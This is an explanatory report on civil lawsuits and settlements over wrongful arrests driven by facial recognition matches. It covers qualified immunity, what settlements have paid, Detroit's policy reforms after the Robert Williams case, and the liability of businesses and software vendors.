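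State agencies that operate these tools cannot be sued for damages under Section 1983, because the Supreme Court held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that a state and its agencies are not "persons" under that law. In Robert Williams's case, a state examiner chose his face from the results, so he could sue Detroit over what happened next but could not have recovered damages from the state agency. A sheriff may count as a county or state official, depending on the job the sheriff is doing at the time. Courts in Florida's federal circuit have generally treated sheriffs as county officials, but Gualtieri could at least have argued that he was acting for the state when he ran a statewide service.

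Shared systems are common, so the same issue can arise elsewhere. Police in Sparks planned to search the Washoe County sheriff's database of booking photographs and then do a separate analysis, according to The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting*. If a Sparks officer later arrested the wrong person, a disclaimer on each result would help the sheriff but hurt Sparks, which could not claim ignorance of the warning.

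The remaining defendants have their own defenses. Waters has said that he would turn away an officer who offered a facial recognition match as probable cause, and Dillon's arrest also followed a photo lineup, so Dillon will have trouble showing an official policy of arresting on matches alone. His lawyers would do better to challenge the practice of treating a match and a lineup together as enough for an arrest, which the State Attorney's Office defended in Jalil Richardson's case. If a court finds that the combination does not amount to probable cause, an agency that regularly relied on it could be liable for that custom.

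Both versions of Dillon's complaint also ask for a permanent injunction to change police practice. A past injury alone is not enough to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not seek one because he had not shown that they were likely to choke him again. Dillon has a somewhat better argument than Lyons did. If his photograph is still in the database and police run another search for the man from the McDonald's, the software may well return his face again. But that argument would be most natural against the operator, which he is no longer suing.

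State law offers an easier claim, but for less money. Florida lets people sue a city or sheriff's office for many wrongs that employees commit on the job, without having to prove a policy or custom. For an arrest in 2024, however, the state limited recovery to $200,000 per person unless the legislature approved more. Section 1983 has no such cap, so plaintiffs with large losses usually take on the harder task of proving that the city itself was at fault.

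## What have settlements paid, and what have they changed?

Police agencies have paid four of the eighteen people in the documented cases, all through settlements. None of the eighteen has won damages from a jury. Together the four received about $910,000, although the evidence for the $300,000 reported for Nijeer Parks is weak. No new police settlement appears to have become public in 2026. The casino that stopped Jason Killinger settled with him for an undisclosed sum.

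Only Robert Williams's agreement with Detroit is known to have required police to change how they work.

### Two suits against one Detroit detective

Michael Oliver and Robert Williams each sued Detective Donald Bussa and the City of Detroit. Both cases settled, and Judge Laurie Michelson, who handled both, dismissed them less than two months apart in the summer of 2024. Williams received nearly three times as much as Oliver, though he had spent less time in custody.

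Oliver was 27 and driving to work when police arrested him on July 31, 2019. They accused him of snatching a phone in May, based on footage from the victim's cell phone. The detective's still from that footage was distorted and showed a dark-skinned man in a red hoodie, but not his face clearly, according to Kamani. Oliver spent more than two days in jail.

Oliver sued in a Michigan court in September 2020. The city moved the case to federal court, where Michelson kept the constitutional claims and sent the state law claims back, so Oliver had two cases. It took him two years to get an agreed order for the scores and candidates from the search.

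In March 2023 the defendants asked Judge Michelson to end the case without a trial. They argued that a state court had already decided the question of probable cause against Oliver, that an eyewitness had identified him, and that Bussa had not made the arrest himself. Judge Levy later rejected the last argument in Woodruff's case, but Woodruff still lost, mainly because of an eyewitness identification. Oliver was at real risk of getting nothing. The defendants withdrew their motion during settlement talks, and he accepted $110,000.

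Williams had a stronger case. In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driver's license photograph of Williams. According to the ACLU, which represented Williams, Detroit police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the same video. The lineup was therefore a poor check on the software's match, which came from the same footage. The ACLU says the warrant application omitted facts that would have alerted the magistrate to these problems.

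Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. He was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, according to his *First Amended Complaint*. The complaint also quotes James Craig, then the police chief, telling the city's Board of Police Commissioners that Bussa had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Such an arrest would be hard to defend before a jury.

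Williams sued in April 2021, alleging false arrest and failure to train. He also alleged racial discrimination under Michigan law, because the software misidentifies Black people more often. The two sides then argued over evidence for two years, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A magistrate judge granted his motion to compel discovery in 2022. In June 2023 his lawyers asked for sanctions, partly because the city had sent an unprepared witness to testify for it. The same month, the city won an order requiring Williams to undergo a mental examination. He settled a year later for $300,000.

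The lineup witnesses probably explain part of the gap between the two payments. Oliver's lawyers had to overcome an eyewitness and an earlier court decision on probable cause. Williams's lawyers faced no witness who had seen the thief, and the police chief was unwilling to defend the investigation.

### Vague words in two warrants

Police stopped Randal Quran Reid while he was driving outside Atlanta on the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana. He had never been to the state. Thieves had stolen expensive purses from a consignment shop in the parish, and Detective Andrew Bartholomew of the sheriff's office had used Clearview AI to identify Reid. Bartholomew's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention the software, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A Baton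 Rouge detective then relied on Bartholomew's identification to get a second warrant against Reid for a similar theft.

Reid spent nearly a week in jail. His lawyer pointed out physical differences between Reid and the man on the video, and the sheriff's office withdrew the warrants. Phone records later placed Reid in Georgia. The sheriff's office had also obtained and withdrawn warrants against two other people for the same theft. The same judge had signed all of them on the word of "a credible source".

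Reid sued Sheriff Joe Lopinto, Bartholomew and others in Georgia in 2023, and the case moved to federal court in New Orleans. He alleged that the sheriff's office had used facial recognition since at least 2019 without a policy or training. In May 2025 he settled for $200,000, and the office admitted no fault. The settlement was eight times the $25,000 contract the office awarded Clearview in 2019.

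His false arrest claim closely resembled Osorio's, since the phrase "a credible source" hides a software match at least as well as "investigatory tools" does. The claim might have let a federal judge in Louisiana rule on such an affidavit before Judge Meredith did in Kentucky.

Nijeer Parks's case began with a shoplifting in Woodbridge, New Jersey, in January 2019. The thief left behind fingerprints, a water bottle with his DNA, a sneaker and a fake Tennessee driver's license. An officer photographed the license with a cell phone and emailed the picture to an investigator in Rockland County, New York, who "altered the photo on the license a little" and ran a search that returned one possible match. Within half an hour the Woodbridge detective replied, "that's him". Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU's New Jersey affiliate, reconstructed these events from records that came out in the lawsuit.

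The detective told the judge who signed the warrant that he had received a "high profile comparison", a term he had made up, and that the two photographs showed the same person. When Parks heard that police were looking for him, he went to the station to clear his name and spent ten days in jail.

The $300,000 figure comes from Humanoid Liability, an unofficial website about AI lawsuits, which also reports that Woodbridge admitted no wrongdoing. A court filing or township record would be better evidence. The settlement itself matters more for later cases than the exact sum, because ACLU-NJ had said that *Parks v. McCormac* could be the first case in which a judge, with full evidence from discovery, ruled on police liability for misusing the technology. The ACLU later had the same hope for Woodruff's case, which also ended without a ruling on the software.

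### What an hour in jail is worth

| Person | Time in custody | Payment | Payment per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | 30 hours | $300,000 | $10,000 |
| Michael Oliver | More than two days | $110,000 | At most about $2,300 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Nearly a week | $200,000 | At least about $1,200 |
| Nijeer Parks | Ten days | $300,000, if the report is right | About $1,250 |

These rates are only a rough comparison and can't predict what the next person will get. Four payments are too few to show a pattern, and the harm from an arrest does not grow evenly with time in custody. Someone can lose a job or a child's trust at the start, and an eleventh day in jail may add less harm than the first. Williams's daughters saw his arrest, and that harm did not depend on how long he was held. Part of what Detroit spent may also be missing from his rate, because the ACLU of Michigan announced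 that the city would pay damages and attorneys' fees but gave no separate amounts.

Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for about 11 hours, received nothing. Her lawyer says Detroit had offered a settlement, but her side turned it down.

The amount also depends on the odds of winning. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a jury that sided with the plaintiff would award $1 million, and both sides put the chance of that at 30%. If a trial would cost the plaintiff another $50,000, going to trial is worth $250,000 to him on average. The city would spend $150,000 on its own defense. If it lost, it would also have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers, because federal law lets people who win civil rights suits recover reasonable fees. Say those fees come to $500,000. The average cost of a trial to the city is then:

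0.30 × ($1,000,000 + $500,000) + $150,000 = $600,000

Both sides are better off with any payment between $250,000 and $600,000. If qualified immunity cuts the plaintiff's chance of winning to 10%, the range falls to between $50,000 and $300,000, though his injury is the same. An officer's immunity can therefore reduce a settlement even if no judge rules on it.

### What a settlement leaves undecided

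A settlement ends the case without a ruling on whether the arrest was lawful. The Detroit agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), states that it is a compromise and is "not to be construed as an admission of liability". "With prejudice" means Williams cannot sue again over the same arrest.

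Settling is a sensible choice for each plaintiff, but it leaves the next one with no precedent to cite. An officer loses qualified immunity only if earlier court decisions made the law clear, and a settlement is not a court decision. Detroit paid Oliver and Williams in 2024, but Levy wrote in 2025 that nobody had cited a ruling that would have warned the detective in Woodruff's case.

A city also has some control over which cases reach a judge, since it can settle strong claims and fight weak ones. Detroit's cases roughly fit this pattern, though nothing shows that the city planned it. It settled with Williams, whose lineup witness had never seen the thief, and won against Woodruff, whose witness had spent hours with the offender. Lawyers who read only the published opinions would think police have behaved better than they have.

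Even lawsuits that settle uncover evidence. Discovery in Williams's case produced police testimony, expert reports and internal memos, which the ACLU has published. In November 2022 Detroit agreed to give Oliver the documents it was producing for Williams. Without Parks's lawsuit, the public would probably not know about the half-hour decision in Woodbridge.

### Who pays

American cities and counties commonly pay for lawsuits against their officers, which is called indemnification. Detroit's City Council approved the $300,000 for Williams in May 2024, according to *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, a report by the Michigan political news service MIRS. A lawyer from the city's law department signed the dismissal for all the defendants, including Bussa.

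The public copy of the agreement blacks out the release that deals with the money, so it does not show whether Bussa, the detective whose investigation the previous chief had called sloppy, contributed. He probably did not, because the council voted on the full $300,000. The visible pages define the defendants making the promises as the city and its police chief, James White, and impose no personal obligation on Bussa. In Reid's case, the sheriff's office paid the settlement.

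This weakens one of the main reasons for qualified immunity, since an officer whose employer pays does not face personal ruin over an honest mistake. Defenders of immunity can answer that an employer may refuse to pay, especially if a jury awards punitive damages, and that years of litigation burden an officer even when someone else pays. The detectives here did bear that burden, as Bussa spent nearly four years as a defendant in Oliver's case alone.

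Settlements also put less pressure on the department to change because the public pays them. The Oliver and Williams settlements cost Detroit $410,000 combined, about a sixth of the $2.37 million it had spent on facial recognition through 2022, a total reported by BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Taxpayers paid for both. A payment affects officers' behavior only if the city holds someone in the department responsible for it, so the other terms of Williams's settlement arguably matter more than the money.

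### What Detroit agreed to

Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change in policy, and he sued when that failed, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*. By the time he settled, he wanted police to stop using the technology. Detroit refused, but it agreed to detailed rules on when officers may search, how they run lineups and what evidence they need for an arrest.

The city agreed to these rules in the settlement, but a court probably could not have imposed them, because under *Lyons*, Williams would have had to show that Detroit police were likely to arrest him by mistake again.

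The central rule forbids police from arresting someone, or requesting an arrest warrant, based on a software lead alone or on a lead plus a lineup. Officers need "additional independent reliable evidence". The ban on relying on a lead plus a lineup matters most, because Detroit's earlier safeguards did not prevent Woodruff's arrest. The city had already told officers in 2019 that a match was only a lead and had required a second review of each match. Police followed those steps and still arrested her because a witness picked her photograph. The new rule treats the match and the lineup as one piece of evidence, and the arithmetic of look-alike lineups suggests that they nearly are.

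Other rules deal with specific errors from the Detroit arrests.

| Rule | An arrest in which police did otherwise |
|---|---|
| Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a lineup | Robert Williams: the witness had only seen the video |
| A supervisor must confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect before a photo lineup | Williams and Woodruff: the lineup followed from the software's lead |
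| The lineup may not include a photograph that came from facial recognition | Williams: the lineup was built around the software's match |
| Lineup photographs must date from around the time of the crime | Woodruff: her photograph was eight years old |
| Nobody present at a photo lineup may know who the suspect is | Woodruff: the lead detective was present |

The officer must also show the photographs one at a time, because a witness who sees six faces together can pick the one that looks most like the person they remember. ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor described this problem to Michigan Public as using a computer "to create a rigged lineup". Police must record the procedure if possible and note how confident the witness is.

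Police may run a facial recognition search only on a still image and only when investigating a violent crime or a home invasion, so a shoplifting like the one at Shinola does not qualify. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any lead. The investigator needs written approval from two commanding officers before making an arrest or requesting a warrant. The department classes a violation as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal.

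The paperwork may be the most useful part in court. The examiner fills out a report with the original image, any edited version, the flaws that make the result less reliable, and the number of faces the search returned. The report also includes a warning that any result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photograph in the database. The officer must attach the report to a request for a warrant against anyone it names. In Woodruff's case, the reviewers would have learned from it about the hat, the turned head and the 73 candidates.

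It is hard to accuse an officer who attaches the report of hiding the search, but leaving it out breaks a written rule that the city has trained him on, which helps a plaintiff prove recklessness. New detectives receive the training, as do officers in their annual courses and, within a year of the settlement, detectives in precinct units that use the technology. It covers the software's lower accuracy on darker skin.

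The rules do not define "independent reliable evidence", and their examples include eyewitness testimony along with DNA and phone data. A witness who recognizes the offender from the neighborhood is independent of the software, but a hurried supervisor could also accept witnesses who are not. Requiring approval also helps only if the approvers ask questions, as Woodruff's warrant showed.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 28, 2028. During that time the department may not propose changes that weaken the new protections, and it must show the ACLU of Michigan any other changes it proposes. Only a party to the agreement can go to court over a breach. Someone Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2027 could bring an ordinary lawsuit, but would have to rely on Williams and his lawyers to enforce the agreement. After June 2028 the police commissioners could approve weaker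 rules.

### A review with no published findings

The agreement also required the department to review its old cases within 180 days, by late December 2024. Auditors had to use a search log that began in February 2017 to find every arrest or warrant up to August 10, 2023 that followed a software lead. For each one, they had to record whether police held a lineup and what independent evidence police had. If police had no evidence beyond the lead and a lineup, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

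This may have been the most valuable term, because it could have found people nobody knows about. Mayor, the ACLU lawyer, told the Associated Press that people arrested on a match and a lineup face "significant pressure to plead guilty", especially if they have a record (quoted in White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

In April 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the department had finished the review but could not immediately supply a summary of the findings. The agreement does not require the department to publish them or to contact the people it arrested. It leaves disclosure to the prosecutor, who "may" pass the information to defense lawyers, according to an ACLU summary (2024), so it is unknown whether the review has helped anyone.

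### Did Detroit's searches and arrests change?

Detroit police's facial recognition searches fell sharply after peaking in 2021. The 2020 figures come from BridgeDetroit, and the 2021 peak comes from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), a presentation to the police commissioners, and the 2025 total comes from the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026).

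| Year | Searches | Searches that produced a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2021 | 136 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

The settlement cannot explain the whole drop, because it took effect only at the end of June 2024. Even if police ran all 27 of that year's searches before then, they would have been searching at only about half the 2023 rate. Woodruff's lawsuit became national news in August 2023. Within days, Chief White announced that detectives could no longer put facial recognition images in photo lineups and that two captains would review warrants (Insurance Journal, 2023). The police commissioners approved the new directives a month before the settlement.

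The department attributes the decline to the policy changes, and says it worked with the ACLU on the policy. Settlement talks with Williams had also begun by the time White spoke, so the publicity was probably not the only cause. The settlement clearly added a review of old cases and gave a court the power to stop the city from quietly dropping the rules once attention moved on.

The department told BridgeDetroit that it keeps no data on how often a search leads to an arrest or a conviction, so nobody can say how arrests changed. No wrongful arrests from Detroit searches are publicly known after Woodruff's, but this is weak evidence that the new safeguards work because police now run so few searches. Police ran 353 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and one led to a known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the 36 searches in 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.1 wrongful arrests even under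 the old rules. The drop in searches has probably protected more people than the better lineups.

It may also have let some offenders go free. Possible matches fell from 40 in 2023 to one in 2025, and the department has not said whether any violent crimes went unsolved as a result. Victoria Camille, a police commissioner, told BridgeDetroit that the technology should be a "last resort". The racial makeup of the people searched has not changed much. In 2023, 97 of the 102 unidentified people in the images were Black, and in 2025 all nine were Black men.

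The other agencies that settled changed less, as far as outsiders can tell. Kamani's summary of Oliver's settlement mentions a payment but no new rules. Before Parks settled, Reisman wrote that even if Parks won, Woodbridge police would not be required to change their practices. In January 2023, a Jefferson Parish deputy chief reminded commanders that arrests need evidence beyond a match, but that was more than two years before Reid was paid.

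Detroit's agreement also binds only Detroit, so other Michigan police agencies can use the state's facial recognition system without following the same rules. Detroit police have not paid for their own facial recognition software since 2022, but they can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches. The department says it includes these searches in its reports to the commissioners. When BridgeDetroit asked how many searches Detroit had requested from the state police since 2020, the state put the cost of producing the records at $1,000.

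## What if a shop, casino or bank supplied the match?

Private businesses run some of the searches that lead to wrongful arrests. A casino's system picked out Jason Killinger, and a bank investigator gave Maryland police Kimberlee Williams's name. In Houston, two retailers helped police identify Harvey Murphy as the suspect in an armed robbery. His lawyers say he was in a California jail at the time.

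A business that supplies a match does not have an officer's qualified immunity, but state law generally protects people who report a suspected crime in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. The more a business does beyond reporting what it believes, the weaker that protection becomes.

### Where the protection ends

Police depend on victims and witnesses, who are often mistaken, and fewer of them would call if they could owe damages for every mistake. The protection is also consistent with malicious prosecution law, which requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant influenced the decision to prosecute. A business can answer that police investigated and decided for themselves.

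That answer doesn't hold if the business lied. A guard who says he recognized a thief, when a computer suggested the name, has misled police about the basis for the identification, which is what they most need to judge. Recklessness is harder to define, and states differ on whether it is enough to make the business liable. For police officers, federal courts ask whether the officer "had obvious reasons to doubt the accuracy" of what he reported, a test quoted in a letter from the ACLU (2026) to Montgomery County police in Maryland. A similar test would suit a shop that passes on a match after noticing that the suspect is the wrong height.

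Detaining someone creates a separate claim. A shop that only calls the police can say that an officer made the arrest, but if its guards handcuff a customer, the shop itself has detained him and must justify doing so.

A business that acts jointly with police can also face a federal claim under Section 1983, which otherwise covers only people using state authority. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a store in *Adickes v. S. H. Kress & Co.* (1970). The store had refused to serve Sandra Adickes, a white teacher who came to its Mississippi lunch counter with her Black students, and police arrested her for vagrancy after she left. The Court said she could win against the store if she proved that an employee and a police officer had reached an understanding to refuse her service or have her arrested because she was with Black people. An ordinary call to the police is not such an understanding,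 but a standing arrangement in which a store runs searches for officers comes closer to one.

Even a business that acted jointly with police would probably not have qualified immunity. In *Wyatt v. Cole* (1992), the Supreme Court denied it to private defendants who had used a state law to have a sheriff seize a business partner's cattle and tractor. The Court left open whether they could raise good faith as a defense.

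### Six months in jail on a bank's tip

On December 26 and 27, 2019, a woman used forged checks to withdraw about $17,000 from a SunTrust branch in Potomac, Maryland. One of the bank's investigators posted camera stills on CrimeDex, a network where police and corporate investigators share bulletins and ask for tips, according to The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026), a republished Washington Post story.

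In March 2020 the bank's investigator told Montgomery County police that someone who saw the bulletin had "suggested, using facial recognition software," that Williams was the suspect, and that a comparison of photographs had led to her identification. He did not say who had responded to the bulletin, which image the search used, how many other people it returned or who had compared the photographs.

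Detective Brandon Mengedoht wrote in April that he was "unsure how" the bank had identified Williams and that police would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried one out. Detective Michael Adami, who applied for the charges, knew from the bank's memo that software had produced the name but did not mention the software. He wrote that "the bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect", that she had a 2017 arrest in Oklahoma for writing bad checks, and that he had confirmed the identification by comparing photographs himself.

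About a week after his first report, the investigator wrote to police in Anne Arundel and Prince George's counties, where a woman had made similar withdrawals. He told them that she "was recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery case, but did not mention the software. Both departments compared photographs and filed their own charges. One unexplained search had led to 16 charges, 12 of them felonies, in three counties. Randal Quran Reid's case in Louisiana also grew when a second detective relied on the first one's identification.

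Williams knew none of this when she went with a daughter who was delivering food to Fort Sill, an Army base near her home in Lawton, Oklahoma, in June 2021. Guards checked her identification and found a Maryland warrant. She spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail before an officer took her to Maryland, where she had never been. An officer there told her, "It's very obvious it's you." She offered to take a polygraph test and said relatives could confirm where she had been.

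Montgomery County prosecutors dropped their case on October 14, but Williams went from that county's jail to one in Prince George's County. The other two counties dismissed their charges on December 13 and 17. She spent 177 days in jail, 64 of them after Montgomery County dropped its case.

She lost her job, and she had a serious case of flu while in jail. In 2025 she developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and as of April 2026 she could not walk. Her doctor thinks the flu was a likely cause, though the ACLU acknowledges that nobody can be certain.

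Police had some reason to suspect her. She had several convictions for writing bad checks and had served about two years in prison, and detectives in three counties thought she looked like the woman on camera. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, disagreed, pointing to differences in the two women's noses, eyes and moles.

Her record may also be less of a coincidence than it seems. If the search used arrest photographs, everyone it returned had been arrested before, and whoever ran it may have picked Williams from the list because her record fit the crime. In that case, her record was part of the reason she was chosen, so it can't also be evidence that the choice was right.

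Detroit's police chief, James White, said in 2023 that detectives need evidence, apart from the software, that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime" (Fortune, 2024). Asking whether Williams had the opportunity would probably have cleared him. Police also had a better lead, because one of the fraudulent checks was payable to a name with no connection to the victims' accounts. The ACLU found no record that anyone had looked into that name.

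### Nobody recorded who ran the search

Almost everyone who contributed to Williams's arrest can point to someone else.

| Who | Part in the arrest | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown CrimeDex user | Ran the search and sent back her name | Only offered a tip, and nobody has identified them |
| CrimeDex | Carried the bulletin | Its founder says it runs no searches itself |
| SunTrust's investigator | Gave her name to three police departments | Believed the identification and left the decision to police |
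| Montgomery County police | Applied for charges without mentioning the software | A detective compared the photographs, and a court commissioner reviews all charges |
| Anne Arundel and Prince George's police | Charged her after their own photo comparisons | The bank never told them about the software |

Without the name of whoever ran the search, a lawyer cannot tell which rules apply. If it was a police officer in another state, Williams might have had a Section 1983 claim against that officer, who could have raised qualified immunity. If it was a private investigator, Williams would probably have had to rely on state law, and the investigator could have claimed good faith. Without the name, nobody can check whether the image was good enough or how many faces the software returned, either.

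A lawsuit could have forced the bank to hand over the respondent's message, if the bank still had it. But Williams learned only years later that software had picked her out. The ACLU accepts that the time to sue has passed, though it believes the Montgomery police would otherwise have owed her damages. The limit is three years, according to the Daily Record. If that period began when the last county dropped its charges, it ended in December 2024. Truist, which SunTrust became part of, did not answer the Post's questions.

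A claim against the bank would have been weakest over the Montgomery County charges, because the investigator disclosed the software and Mengedoht saw that the tip needed checking. It would have been stronger in the other two counties, because "was recognized" reads as though someone who knew Williams had seen the pictures, and because the charges there kept her in jail for the last 64 days. The bank could still have answered that its investigator sincerely believed the identification and chose his words loosely. That might have defeated the claim in a state that requires a knowing falsehood.

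The ACLU wants Montgomery County police to stop relying on searches by outsiders. The department's policy sets standards for its own searches but has no rule for results from elsewhere. Under a complete ban, police would lose some good leads. Companies and private investigators often share search results with police, according to Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Police could instead refuse any result that comes without the searcher's name, the image, the software and the number of candidates. The bank's memo had none of these, so that rule would have stopped the Williams case in March 2020 unless the bank could have supplied them.

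### The guards at the Peppermill

Jason Killinger had a much more direct claim against the Peppermill casino, because its guards detained him before police arrived. According to his *Complaint*, a guard approached him at a blackjack machine soon after 3 a.m. and called him Mike. Killinger showed his driver's license, and the guard apologized and backed off. Moments later, several guards surrounded him, handcuffed him and told him he was under arrest for trespassing. In the security office, they tried to make him admit he was the man the casino had barred. Officer Richard Jager arrived between 4:00 and 4:30.

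No police officer had made any decision before then, so the casino could not blame anyone else for the first hour or so. It also had better ways to check Killinger's identity than most police departments do. He says he had gambled there hundreds of times and had handed a craps dealer his Peppermill player's card that night. The casino also kept a copy of the license of the barred man, who was five years older and 50 pounds lighter than Killinger and had hazel eyes instead of blue.

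These are Killinger's allegations, and the guards may have honestly believed that one man was using two names. Honest belief is a better defense for a mistaken call to the police than for handcuffing someone, because detaining a person usually requires reasonable grounds as well.

Killinger settled with the casino on confidential terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest for Crime*.

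If the claim against the casino had continued, Killinger could have cited *Adickes* to argue that the casino was working jointly with police, since Reno officers apparently asked it for help identifying suspects. The casino would have replied that helping with other suspects does not prove an understanding with police about him, a strong answer unless the records showed a regular arrangement.

### Harvey Murphy's suit against Macy's

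In January 2022, two armed robbers stole cash and sunglasses worth thousands of dollars from a Sunglass Hut store in Houston. Harvey Murphy spent ten days in jail for the robbery. El-Yaouti (2024) reports in *Macy's Hit With $10M Lawsuit After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Software* that Houston police had shared a release in which Macy's and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Sunglass Hut, said facial recognition software had produced a positive identification. Retail Customer Experience, a trade news site, reports that a Macy's representative also told police that camera footage showed Murphy had robbed two stores.

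*Man Sues Sunglass Hut, Macy’s over False Imprisonment, Sexual Assault*, Androvett's press release announcing Murphy's suit, says he was living in California at the time. His lawyers say he was in a Sacramento jail on unrelated charges. The Houston charges did not hold up, but Murphy says attackers beat and sexually assaulted him in a jail bathroom before his release.

In January 2024, Murphy sued both companies and three individuals for $10 million in a Texas state court. These accounts date from around that time, and none reports an outcome. He is not on the ACLU's list, so his case brings the number of documented arrests to at least nineteen.

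His case against the retailers depends on what they told police as well as on the software's mistake. Police departments and vendors have long warned that a match is only a lead, so a company that reports a "positive identification" overstates what it knows. The retailers could answer that they believed the identification and that police should have checked it. The second point has some force, because police can more easily find out whether a man was in jail on a given day than a department store can.

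Most of Murphy's $10 million demand probably reflects the assault, since Nijeer Parks also spent ten days in jail and reportedly received $300,000. The retailers could argue that they did not run the jail and should not pay for what other people did there. Murphy could reply that violence in jail is a foreseeable result of accusing a man of armed robbery.

### Is a business easier to sue than the police?

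Past settlements do not yet show what a business is likely to pay when it supplied the match. Police agencies have paid four people about $910,000 in total, but the amount of the only known settlement by a business is secret. Public agencies often have to disclose what they pay, while a private company can require confidentiality as a term of the settlement, which leaves the next plaintiff without that figure to help value a similar claim.

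The incentives are easier to compare using the invented numbers from the police settlement example, with a $1 million award at stake. The one difference is that a business that loses under state law usually doesn't have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers.

| Defendant | Plaintiff's chance of winning | Payments that leave both sides better off than a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Police, immunity unlikely | 30% | $250,000 to $600,000 |
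| Police, immunity likely | 10% | $50,000 to $300,000 |
| Business that detained the person | 30% | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| Business that only made a report | 10% | $50,000 to $250,000 |

In this example, protection for good-faith reports helps a business about as much as immunity helps an officer. A business is easier to hold liable mainly when it did more than report, as the Peppermill did. The actual odds will vary by case, and officers are not certain to get immunity either, as Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit in Kentucky has shown so far.

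As a defendant, a business has some disadvantages that the table leaves out. An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit on the job, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a policy or custom, as he would against a city under Section 1983. A jury may be able to award punitive damages, which Section 1983 does not allow against cities. Florida's $200,000 limit on state law claims protects public agencies but not shops. A retailer may also settle early because it doesn't want its customers to read about the case.

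But the plaintiff has to know that a business was involved. Reporters can request police records, but a company's internal emails usually stay private until someone sues. Killinger knew who had accused him as soon as the guards surrounded him, while Williams did not learn how a bank had come to name her until it was too late to sue.

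## Can the company that made the software be made to pay?

No American court appears to have ordered a facial recognition vendor to pay someone police wrongly arrested. Few plaintiffs have sued a vendor, and among the facial recognition suits described so far, only Nijeer Parks's in New Jersey is known to have named one.

Tyler Technologies, a Texas company that makes court-record software, has paid to settle two class actions by people who said its systems got them arrested or kept them in jail. In both cases, a federal judge refused to dismiss a negligence claim against the company. So a software maker can owe money for a wrongful arrest or detention, but an incorrect court record differs from a facial recognition match, which only indicates that two faces look similar.

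Leaving aside gunshot and weapon detectors, these are the known suits against vendors:

| Company | Suit | What allegedly went wrong | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | A facial recognition search returned his photograph | No ruling against it or payment by it is public |
| Tyler Technologies and five others | People held in the Shelby County jail, Tennessee | A new computer system lost track of detainees and missed a recalled warrant | Shared in a $4.9 million settlement in 2021 |
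| Tyler Technologies | Users of the courts in North Carolina | Old warrants still looked active | Agreed in 2026 to create a compensation fund |

### Why plaintiffs leave the vendor out

According to Biometric Update's *ACLU wants trial to prove police agency was wrong in biometrics-based arrest*, Parks sued the biometrics manufacturer Idemia and the government agencies involved in his arrest, and the defendants asked the judge to rule for them without a trial. The case settled before any published decision on what a vendor owes.

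At first, Parks had trouble finding out whom to sue. Engadget's *Man sues police over a facial recognition-related wrongful arrest* reported that it was unclear which system had matched him. Clearview AI's founder said the agencies that analyzed the photograph were not using his product at the time. ID Tech Wire later reported that the technology was Idemia's. Jason Killinger had a similar problem in Reno, where the maker of the casino's system had still not been publicly identified months after he sued.

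Other plaintiffs sued only public officials and agencies. Randal Quran Reid's *Complaint for Damages* (2023) named a deputy and a sheriff but not Clearview AI, whose software the deputy had used. Kylese Perryman sued over an arrest in Minnesota. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, he blames police and prosecutors in Bloomington and Hennepin County, seeks more than $250,000, and is asking the court to stop both from using facial recognition to identify suspects.

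The plaintiffs' own arguments help explain this. Robert Williams's *First Amended Complaint* says it is widely accepted that a match does not amount to probable cause, and that the detective "essentially relied entirely on facial recognition". This argument against the detective also helps the vendor. A plaintiff can consistently argue that the detective ignored an obvious limit and that the company should have expected him to, but a jury may mainly blame the detective.

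Facial recognition companies have paid over matters other than wrongful arrests. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement in which Clearview AI gave people a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, over its collection of their photographs without consent. The plaintiffs could rely on an Illinois law about face data, so they did not have to show that anyone had been arrested. No comparable statute sets damages for a false match.

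### The Shelby County jail

In November 2016, Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, switched its courts and jail to a new set of linked computer systems. Tyler supplied Odyssey, the software for the criminal courts. People began to disappear from the records almost immediately.

Travis Boyd said the system took seven days to show that he was in custody, and no one reviewed whether police had probable cause to arrest him until then. Cortez Brown said the jail held him for a week after a court dismissed his charges. Keith Burgess said police arrested him and held him for five days on a warrant that a court had already recalled, and that the system did not show the recall until four months later. One local judge apologized for the system and asked how it could lose somebody for three weeks.

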